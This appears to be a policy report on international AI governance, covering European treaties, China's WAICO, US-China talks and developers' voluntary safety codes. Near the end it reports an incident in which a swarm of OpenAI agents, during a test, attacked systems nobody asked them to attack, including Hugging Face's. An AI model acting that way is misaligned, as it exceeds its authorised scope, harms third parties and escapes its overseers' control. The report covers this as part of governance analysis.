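The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights takes effect once five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the Council's own members. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it the day it opened for signature, under President Biden.

Most of the negotiators were from democracies, but they still weakened the text. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to cover public authorities but not companies. Under the compromise, each party may either apply the treaty's duties to companies directly or address the risks from companies by other means. Parties also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore ratify it without placing any new limit on how its developers train models.

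The EU's AI Act goes much further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Act is the strongest evidence for the view that similar states can reach deeper agreements. But the EU could adopt it by weighted majority in institutions it had spent decades building, and no group of states could adopt a new global accord that way.

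Even among EU members, governments with promising developers wanted weaker rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the models underlying many AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's leading developers at the time. All three countries were EU democracies with open economies, so their resistance is better explained by what they thought they might lose than by a difference in values. Most developers affected by the final rules are American, which also made the rules easier for European governments to accept.

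### Fifteen instruments on one scale

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 as an organisation open to any sovereign state. A year later, shortly before its founding, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with fourteen other instruments. They scored how strongly each one emphasised various principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores:

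orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means more emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and a negative one means more emphasis on rights and safety. The table groups the results by who could join.

| Entry rule | Instruments and orientation scores |
|---|---|
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI (−1.0), network of AI safety institutes (−1.0), G7 code for AI developers (−1.5), Council of Europe convention (−1.5) |
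| Open to every state | WAICO (+2.0), China's 2023 AI governance initiative (+1.5), UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (+1.0), UN panel and dialogue (0.0) |
| Regional | African Union strategy (+1.5), ASEAN guide (0.0), EU AI Act (−2.0) |
| Limited group | BRICS statement (+2.0), Seoul summit (−0.5), Bletchley summit (−1.0) |
| Capability | OECD principles (−1.0) |

All four instruments that admit members based on shared values emphasise rights and safety, and none of the instruments open to every state has a negative score. Guey and colleagues conclude that two models of AI governance are emerging. In one, like-minded states write rules together, while the other aims to include as many states as possible in cooperation on access to AI.

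The link between entry rules and orientation comes partly from the method. If a founding text describes members as committed to human rights, the same sentence can both show that entry depends on values and raise the score for rights. Orientation also varies a good deal among instruments with the same entry rule. Scores for the three regional instruments range from −2.0 for the EU AI Act, the lowest of any instrument, to +1.5.

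States can also commit to shared values in a founding text without having similar political regimes. The Global Partnership on AI committed its members to human rights and shared democratic values. Singapore and India, which V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies, were among its founders in 2020 and did not have to change their regimes to join.

The formula favours positive scores because it adds three principles and subtracts only two, giving a range of −2 to +3. An instrument that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1.0, so UNESCO's +1.0 could reflect a broad text as easily as a preference for development. UNESCO's score is also only half a point below that of China's 2023 initiative, so the claim that WAICO would fill an empty position depends on fairly small differences in judgement. The study did not test whether separate coders would have given the same scores.

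Combining rights with safety causes a more serious problem for frontier AI. Suppose one government gives full weight to safety and none to rights, and another does the opposite. Both lose one point, so the index scores them as equally opposed to the sovereignty and development model. Yet the first might sign a rule on testing dangerous models that the second considers unimportant. China's plan for AI governance lists safety and controllability among its principles, and China signed the Bletchley text, which the study scores at −1.0.

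WAICO was particularly hard to place because it did not yet exist, so the study scored a public proposal for it and compared that with texts such as the Council of Europe convention, which governments had negotiated line by line. Governments can promise openness to everyone before they have decided who pays or how members vote. The study partly accounted for this by scoring institutional structure separately, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored 1 out of 5, and the EU AI Act scored 5.

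### WAICO's founding members

On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. China's foreign minister also signed, though Xinhua's wording leaves it unclear whether China is one of the 29.

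Guey and colleagues had made three predictions in June:

- The members would mostly be developing countries that were largely absent from Western-led bodies.
- The founding agreement would set no condition about values or political regime.
- Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI.

The five countries that Xinhua names mostly fit. Russia is the awkward case for the prediction about developing countries, since it has a large industrial economy and belonged to the G8 until 2014. None of the five helped found the Global Partnership. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions the purposes of the UN Charter, consultation and shared benefit, with no test of a country's political system. (Those purposes do include encouraging respect for human rights, so the agreement is not entirely silent on values.)

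The predictions were fairly safe, however, because the researchers based them on existing reports about which regions the invited countries came from. The five members that a state news agency chose to name are also weak evidence about the other 24. They do show that an organisation without a regime test can still attract mostly autocracies. Laos is a one-party state, and V-Dem also classes Russia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan as autocracies, while Indonesia chooses its president in competitive elections. This fits the idea of states sorting themselves by regime type, but all five might equally have joined for access to technology.

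The day after the WAICO signing, President Xi Jinping announced that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars and work with ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). A poor country can accept a training place without taking China's side on how to regulate frontier models, so WAICO's membership is better evidence of demand for technology than of agreement about safety.

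### The United States and China

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This agreement is a harder test of whether states with different interests and values can cooperate, because these two countries have the most to lose from limits on frontier AI.

China calls its AI talks with the United States the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House calls them the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two accounts otherwise described similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Countries can evidently reach a narrow agreement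 despite a dispute over vocabulary, at least while each side can publish its own version.

Biden administration officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the meeting produced no joint agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mistakenly calls the later September talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. Even so, a channel like this can be more useful to governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent from an American laboratory accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. Canada and Britain would probably find it easier to clear up a similar accident through ordinary contacts.

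A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wanted the next round to go further and suggested three subjects, which Wallstreetcn republished in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Officials could discuss what makes a risk serious, how to involve more countries, and which incidents to report, including how quickly and what should happen if a government failed to report one. A reporting deadline with consequences would commit governments to much more than a telephone line would, because they could no longer decide case by case whether to report an incident.

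President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, but no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account of the meeting said AI should remain under human control but set out no military limits. It also notes that President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. The agreement Bessent described covers more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

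Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had confirmed a session of the separate formal dialogue for 27 November, after a first round in September led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. It is unclear whether the November session took place, and no agreed text had appeared by early December. The results of the autumn are therefore an incident channel that was not yet working in mid-November, an oral understanding about military operations, and a promise of guardrails.

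The agreement has not eased the dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China did not mention chips in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

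Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with talks. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A lead may well make talks easier and a treaty less likely, since the United States can exchange warnings without losing its advantage but would give it up by accepting equal limits. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

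### A partnership of middle powers

Other states could proceed without the two leading powers. Countries such as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea could pool money, computing power and researchers to build and test frontier models under common rules. Supporters of shared AI development often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a precedent. In the earlier bargaining example, this would be like the parties at 5 and 9 agreeing without the party at 1.

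Members of such a partnership could agree to more than the United States and China could in a deal with each other, because neither country could veto it. The possible members already share research through the institutes' network, and most are allies. They also control parts of the chip supply. ASML's machines come from the Netherlands, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. In principle, they could use access to these products to influence the United States or China. However, the Dutch government has mostly followed American export policy, so it might be unwilling to use ASML against Washington.

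Cost is a serious obstacle. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Chatham House cites a projection that a single training run could eventually require $100 billion. Ten governments splitting that equally would each pay $10 billion for one model. They would also need chips designed by American companies. KJZZ reports that Trump says he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, a partnership that relied on those companies would be very vulnerable.

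A successful partnership might also make a race more dangerous by adding another competitor. This would depend on whether its members agreed to pause when their own tests found a serious problem. If they had just spent $100 billion to avoid depending on foreign models, they would be under heavy pressure to continue.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers in the United States and China account for 90 per cent of the risk from frontier training. A bilateral rule that cut their risk by a tenth would remove 9 per cent of the total. A partnership responsible for the remaining 10 per cent would have to cut its own risk by 90 per cent to match that. The partnership could do more if it required foreign developers to pass tests before selling to its members, but this might miss models developers kept for internal use.

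The narrow agreement is more valuable for urgent risks, even though it is shallow. A partnership could still help by developing tests that both the United States and China might accept. During the Cold War, neutral countries such as Austria, Finland and Switzerland helped draft compromises between the two blocs at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Allies of the United States would find this role harder, since Beijing might not regard them as neutral. Including Singapore, Brazil or Indonesia could help, though each might also want China's technology and training.

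### Differences or the cost of a binding promise

Only some groups of similar states have gone much further than more diverse groups, which suggests that differences between states are not the main reason agreements are shallow. The EU went further by using its existing power to make law, but the institutes' network did not, and the Council of Europe negotiators weakened their treaty largely because of disagreements among democracies. The burden of binding rules explains these cases better. France, Germany and Italy resisted duties that might have hurt their own developers, and the United States wanted companies left out of a human rights treaty.

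The burden of compliance cannot explain every refusal. The United States declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which would have required it to do almost nothing, and opposed the UN's scientific panel, which can only give advice. Its opposition to the panel seems to reflect a policy preference against global regulation. Such differences in preference better explain which states stay out of undemanding agreements than why so few agreements contain demanding obligations.

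Beijing and Washington may also have similar views on the most demanding proposal, a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several Chinese advisers rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered most and that any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports, as in civil aviation.

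These advisers do not speak for the Chinese government, but their position is close to Trump's refusal to slow down. If both governments want a weak rule on the pace of development, the rule will be weak even if they agree on much else. Gong's proposal also suggests that incident reporting could go further than it has, because it would not make either country fall behind the other.

The burden of a binding limit is hardest to separate from the differences between states in the US-China case. The burden on the United States is heavy partly because it fears what China would do with a lead, and it would probably worry much less about a British lead. The United States has not agreed to training limits with its allies, but this doesn't show whether the burden or the differences prevent agreement, since a limit shared only with allies would still leave China free to catch up.

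## Whether a national indicator can describe a company

Governments would negotiate an accord on frontier AI, but developers would have to carry out most of it. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on its fourth premise, that developers share the position of their home states. If they do, indicators of a country's political regime, economic openness and policy preference also describe its companies. But a company has no elections, tariffs or seat at the United Nations, so each indicator first needs an equivalent that makes sense for a developer.

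### Who controls the company

For a company, political regime could mean how it chooses and constrains its leaders. Developers in the same country differ a good deal on this. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the power to elect most of the board. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board under the company's 2025 restructuring.

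Formal control of a company can differ from actual control, though. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. It is also unclear which kind of control makes an accord more likely. A founder with full control, like an autocrat who faces few veto players, can admit inspectors without asking anyone and can send them away just as easily.

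Regime could also mean what the state can compel a company to do. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In the United States, President Biden issued an order in 2023 that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If a government can order its developers to join an accord or stay out of it, the fourth premise may hold whatever the developers think. But the text of a law doesn't show how often a government uses it, and differences between two companies under the same law must have some other explanation.

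### Foreign customers, foreign chips and published weights

For a developer, the closest counterpart to trade as a share of GDP is the share of revenue that comes from abroad. This can be very different from the home country's trade share. The United States has one of the world's lowest trade shares, yet its largest developers sell almost everywhere. Total foreign revenue doesn't show where the customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so they would lose few customers if Beijing excluded them, while exclusion from Europe could cost them a lot of revenue. Private companies often don't publish their revenue by country.

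A company's dependence on foreign chips varies with how "foreign" is defined. Google designs its own AI chips and OpenAI relies largely on Nvidia's, so neither looks dependent if the definition is based on the designer's nationality. If it is based on where the chips are made, both depend heavily on TSMC in Taiwan. Chinese developers use American and Chinese designs, and some rent foreign chips in data centres abroad, which their public accounts may not show.

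Companies decide whether to publish weights for each model, so it is hard to treat publishing them as a fixed trait of a company. In 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two fairly small models but kept those of its strongest models private.

Averaging these measures into one openness score would hide what each one shows about a developer. Foreign customers give a developer a reason to accept tests that those customers trust. Reliance on foreign chips gives other governments leverage over the developer. Published weights let outsiders test a model without permission. Two developers could have the same score but opposite reasons to join an accord.

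### Positions and lobbying

Public statements on specific proposals are the closest thing a company has to a voting record. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported it. All five companies were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so no national indicator could have predicted the split.

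A company's public statements can differ from what it asks for in private. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials against treating general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for global regulation. Lobbying records help only a little, because American companies must report which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent, but not whether they wanted a bill to pass. China has no comparable public register, and a Chinese developer may not feel free to contradict its government, so its silence is hard to interpret.

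### Six companies in two countries

Using a national indicator to describe a company is a form of ecological inference, and its accuracy depends on how much companies in the same country differ. Suppose two countries have three developers each, and each developer has a score from 0 to 10 for its willingness to accept outside evaluation.

| | Developers in country A | Developers in country B | Share of variation between countries |
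|---|---|---|---|
| Countries differ most | 7, 8, 9 (average 8) | 1, 2, 3 (average 2) | 93% |
| Companies differ most | 1, 7, 10 (average 6) | 0, 3, 9 (average 4) | 7% |

The last column shows how much of the variation in scores the countries account for. The average of all six scores is 5 in both cases. In the first case, the squared distances of the scores from 5 add up to 58. Replacing each score with its country's average reduces that sum to 54, so the countries account for 54/58 of the variation, or 93 per cent. In the second case, they account for 6/90, or 7 per cent.

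Someone who knew nothing about a developer might guess that its score was 5. In the first case, that guess would be wrong by 3 points on average, and using the country's average instead would cut the error to 0.7. In the second case, using the country's average would cut the error only from 3.7 to 3.3. Country A is still the more willing country, but a negotiator who assumed that all its developers were willing would be badly wrong about the one that scored 1. The negotiator might also overlook the developer in country B that scored 9.

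National averages can even reverse a relationship. Suppose developers in country A earn 10, 20 and 30 per cent of their revenue abroad and score 6, 7 and 8 for willingness. Those in country B earn 50, 60 and 70 per cent abroad and score 2, 3 and 4. Within each country, developers with a larger share of foreign revenue are more willing. The national averages suggest the opposite, because developers in country B earn a larger share of their revenue abroad but are less willing. W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) found a similar reversal in US census data. Immigrants were more likely than other residents to be illiterate, but states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy because immigrants had tended to settle in states where most people could read.

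Foreign trade is at least partly a sum of what companies do, so a national trade figure contains some information about them. A democracy score describes the state that companies operate in, which may well influence all of them, but it does not summarise the companies themselves.

### Who joins voluntary codes

Research on two voluntary codes, the UN Global Compact and the environmental standard ISO 14001, shows how much a company's home country matters. Companies that join the Compact, launched in 2000, promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report their progress each year. ISO 14001 is closer to outside evaluation, because auditors certify each site.

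Bennie, Bernhagen and Mitchell (2007), in *The Logic of Transnational Action*, examined which of the world's 2,000 largest companies had joined the Compact. They expected companies that could not easily relocate, such as oil companies tied to their oil fields, to care more about their reputation. De Paula Cidade Miranda (2014), reviewing the research in *The role of institutional pressures in shaping corporate social performance*, reports that larger companies and those in extractive industries were indeed more likely to join. So were companies whose home country had green parties in government or a strong commitment to the United Nations.

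Studying companies from a single country removes the influence of home country. In a study of 1,145 listed American companies, reviewed by De Paula Cidade Miranda, Perez-Batres and colleagues found that companies were more likely to join voluntary codes such as the Compact if they were in dirtier industries, had more spare resources or were under more scrutiny. Companies can also have personal reasons for joining that a dataset may not capture. Byrd interviewed people at two American public relations agencies that had joined, and found that one wanted to reinforce its commitment to the Compact's principles and the other joined because its chairman knew Kofi Annan, then the UN's secretary-general.

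Findings about home country are less consistent. *Corporate citizens and the UN Global Compact* (2013) compared participation in 145 countries and found that more businesses took part in democracies and in countries where other kinds of organisation, such as universities and campaign groups, had also joined. It found no evidence that a country's relationship with the UN or the political strength of environmental interests made a difference. However, another study in De Paula Cidade Miranda's review, by Lim and Tsutsui, found that democracy discouraged companies in developed countries from joining between 2000 and 2007.

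These disagreements are less surprising because the studies include far fewer home countries than companies. In a study of 2,000 companies, every American company has the same value for a national political indicator. Adding or removing a few countries can therefore change the result even when the number of companies is large.

The evidence on export markets is more consistent. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Geographic variations in the early diffusion of corporate voluntary standards*, studied both codes and found more participation in a country when the code was already common among its export customers and the countries that invested in it. Their export result for ISO 14001 agrees with that of Prakash and Potoski. How strongly companies responded still depended on their home country. Foreign membership of the Compact had more influence in more democratic countries, and foreign certification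 under ISO 14001 had more influence in richer ones. Perkins and Neumayer also found tentative evidence that business travellers helped to spread the codes.

Both of these studies compare countries, so they can't show that the exporters themselves joined. For instance, local companies might have joined to copy them. A study of 207 Latin American companies, also by Perez-Batres and colleagues, comes closer to describing individual companies. De Paula Cidade Miranda reports that a listing on the New York Stock Exchange was associated with joining the Compact, which suggests that a company's own foreign ties matter.

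The research suggests that company traits predict which companies in a country will join better than national traits do. Export markets and, less reliably, home country help explain why some countries have more members than others. If the same is true of AI, a national indicator might help predict how many developers in a country would accept evaluators, but it would be little help in predicting which ones.

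### What joining a code shows

Joining a code may reveal little about a company's willingness to accept real constraints, but two studies suggest that even a weakly enforced code can make some difference. De Paula Cidade Miranda's study of more than 4,000 listed companies found that Compact members improved more on the Compact's principles than non-members. Thrall (2021) found that members were more likely to respond openly to allegations of human rights abuses. However, companies already inclined to improve may also have been more likely to join.

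Other companies join and then do little. *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact* (Knudsen, 2011) found that small companies were more likely than large ones to lose their membership, and that where a company was based also mattered. According to De Paula Cidade Miranda, Kim and Lyon found that participants in a separate American greenhouse gas programme generally reported real reductions while their total emissions rose. A developer could similarly publish favourable tests of one model and leave out the others.

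A weak government can also give companies a reason to join. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* considers how poor enforcement of environmental law motivates companies to seek ISO 14001 certification. A company has more to gain from an outside auditor's approval when customers don't trust its government to police it. A developer from a country with little credible regulation might likewise be unusually keen to admit foreign evaluators, provided its government let it.

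### From thousands of companies to about a dozen

By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries had ISO 14001 certificates. The UN Global Compact had over 3,000 business members by March 2007, including 108 (about 22 per cent) of the 500 companies on the *Financial Times*' global list (United Nations, 2007). Most of the largest companies had therefore not joined a fairly undemanding code after almost seven years. Only about a dozen developers train frontier models, so it is hard to tell a national pattern from chance.

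Suppose there are six developers in each of two countries, and five of the twelve sign a code, four from one country and one from the other. Even if nationality had no influence on who signed, a national difference at least this large would occur 24 per cent of the time. With ten times as many companies and the same proportions, it would occur less than one time in a million.

Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China. These countries differ in political regime, legal barriers to capital, UN voting, language and income, so any contrast between American and Chinese developers fits all of these explanations equally well. Adding Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada helps only slightly, because when a country has one leading developer, nobody can separate the country's effect from the company's peculiarities.

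Frontier developers also pay much closer attention to each other than most companies seeking an environmental certificate do. If Google would admit evaluators only after OpenAI had done so, their two decisions would provide little more evidence than one. Governments are also more likely to take an interest. A president may have strong views on whether a foreign institute can test an unreleased AI model, but is unlikely to have any on whether a factory hires an environmental auditor.

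The company traits that worked best in the earlier research are also less useful here. Industry does not distinguish frontier developers, because they are all in the same one, and size distinguishes Google from Mistral much better than from Microsoft. The idea most likely to carry over is that customers and public scrutiny can persuade a company to accept rules its government does not require. It is unclear how strong that effect would be, because evaluators who test an unreleased model may see trade secrets that a report to the Compact would never contain.

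### Measures from public documents

With so few developers, researchers don't need to rely on national averages. They could read what each company has published and score it directly.

| What to measure | Possible score | Public documents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Largest holder's share of votes, and who can remove the chief executive | Company charters and stock exchange filings | Informal power |
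| State compulsion | Government orders that apply to the developer, and government contracts as a share of revenue | Laws, published orders and procurement records | Secret orders |
| Foreign customers | Share of revenue from each major market | Annual reports and lists of countries served | Private companies disclose less |
| Foreign chips | Share of computing power from chips designed abroad, with a separate figure for chips made abroad | Supplier filings and data centre announcements | Rented or smuggled chips |
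| Release of weights | Whether the developer has published the weights of its most capable model | Model releases and licences | Policy can change with the next model |
| Policy preference | Support, opposition or silence on each clause of a proposal | Consultation responses, testimony and letters on bills | Private lobbying |
| Acceptance of evaluation | Who tested a model, when, with what access, and whether they could publish freely | Developers' safety reports and evaluators' own reports | Both may omit refusals |

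A negotiator most needs to know whether a developer accepts evaluation, so the other measures are worth collecting mainly if they help predict this. Evaluators' reports deserve more weight than developers' descriptions of the same tests, since developers have a reason to overstate their cooperation. At least two people should score each document separately, because a phrase such as "appropriate access" can be interpreted in many ways.

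The same records would allow a direct test of whether developers share their governments' positions. For example, an American developer and the US and Chinese governments might all have stated views on the same ten proposals. If the developer agreed with the US government on eight and the Chinese government on three, its nationality would be useful for predicting its positions. It would be much less useful if those numbers were seven and six.

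Even a close match between a company's position and its government's would not show which had influenced the other. France and Germany, for instance, may have adopted their developers' position when they resisted binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Recording the date of each statement would help, but a company can persuade a minister long before either speaks publicly.

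## What AI developers have agreed to so far

The voluntary codes a developer has signed are among the easiest parts of its public record to collect. Five codes and agreements, dated 2023 to 2026, cover most of the leading developers in the United States and China.

### Five codes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, a co-host, stressed that the signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. On paper, this goes further than anything the US and Chinese governments have agreed to on frontier AI. But each company decides for itself how much risk is too much, so it can avoid giving anything up by setting the limit high or raising it later.

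The companies also had to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Zhipu, the Chinese signatory, and Mistral, a French company, were not on the list, so late or missing frameworks were not limited to China.

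In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and disclose their models' capabilities and limits, but they did not promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The EU's code of practice of July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety that explain how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its members support safety research and share information about threats, but membership doesn't limit what they train.

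The table adds the White House accord of September 2026. A dash means a code was not aimed at developers from that country. The EU column uses the August 2025 list of signatories, and the Forum column uses its membership that year.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | EU code | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | – | Signed | Member | Signed |
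| Google | Signed | – | Signed | Member | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | – | Signed | Member | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | – | Signed | Member | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | – | Refused | Member | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | – | Safety chapter only | Not a member | Signed |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | – | Signed | Not a member | – |
| Zhipu (China) | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Not a member | – |
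| DeepSeek (China) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Not a member | – |
| Alibaba (China) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Not a member | – |
| Most demanding duty | Hold back a model above the company's own risk limit | Test models and staff a safety team | Assess and reduce severe risks, with EU law behind the duty | Share safety information | Hire an outside auditor |

Only three of the six American developers joined all four codes open to them. Meta belongs to the Forum but refused the EU code, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI stayed out of the Forum but accepted the EU code's safety chapter. The companies therefore can't be ranked from most to least willing. The Paris Declaration divides them differently again, listing Microsoft but not Google.

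The pattern is reversed in the Seoul column, where Zhipu accepted the same text as its American rivals. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* called the participation of both Chinese and US companies particularly significant, given how differently the two countries regulate technology. The Chinese commitments also overlap with the Seoul text on testing and disclosure. These promises are easy to make, though, and no Chinese developer was on the list for the EU code, the only one of the five that helps a company comply with a specific law.

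### The White House accord

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the companies that signed the one-page White House accord. They promised internal controls on models during training and deployment, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

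The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that measured different things. CNA reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines will make missed commitments easier to spot, but the accord sets no penalty for them.

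The Trump administration had earlier sought a more direct role. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, the president ordered a voluntary system for government review of frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord, which relies on companies to police themselves, as a move in the opposite direction. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy around the government's rules. Secret rules would also do little to help a foreign government decide whether to trust American tests.

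Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and one "that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). This fits the bargaining model in which the least willing party limits what the group can agree to. As with separate emissions limits, a weak joint agreement need not make the more willing members do less. Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators much wider access, and the accord does not prevent it from keeping that promise.

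### Who wants to slow down

Employees raised the idea of slowing down before the best-known proposal from a chief executive. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) also mentions a July statement in which senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged the intense competitive pressure they faced.

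On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

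Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or hacking. He argues that current models do provide useful evidence, so an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He also points out that AI systems now help to build their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

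*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not all endorse the same thing. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Slower releases would do little to address either change that worried Amodei, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the July attack took place during a test.

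Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagrees with Amodei and Altman (UA.News, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*). Both men signed the White House accord two weeks later, which is further evidence that signing it did not commit anyone to slowing down.

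On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed proposals:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help develop the next one | A cap on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, which rises as safety methods improve |
| Condition for going further | Safeguards that match the model's capabilities | Proof of adequate safeguards at each level, starting with whether people can monitor the model |
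| Who enforces it | A government body with power to block training or release | Not specified |

OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence partly by how accurately it predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Enforcing a cap based on this measure would require a common test.

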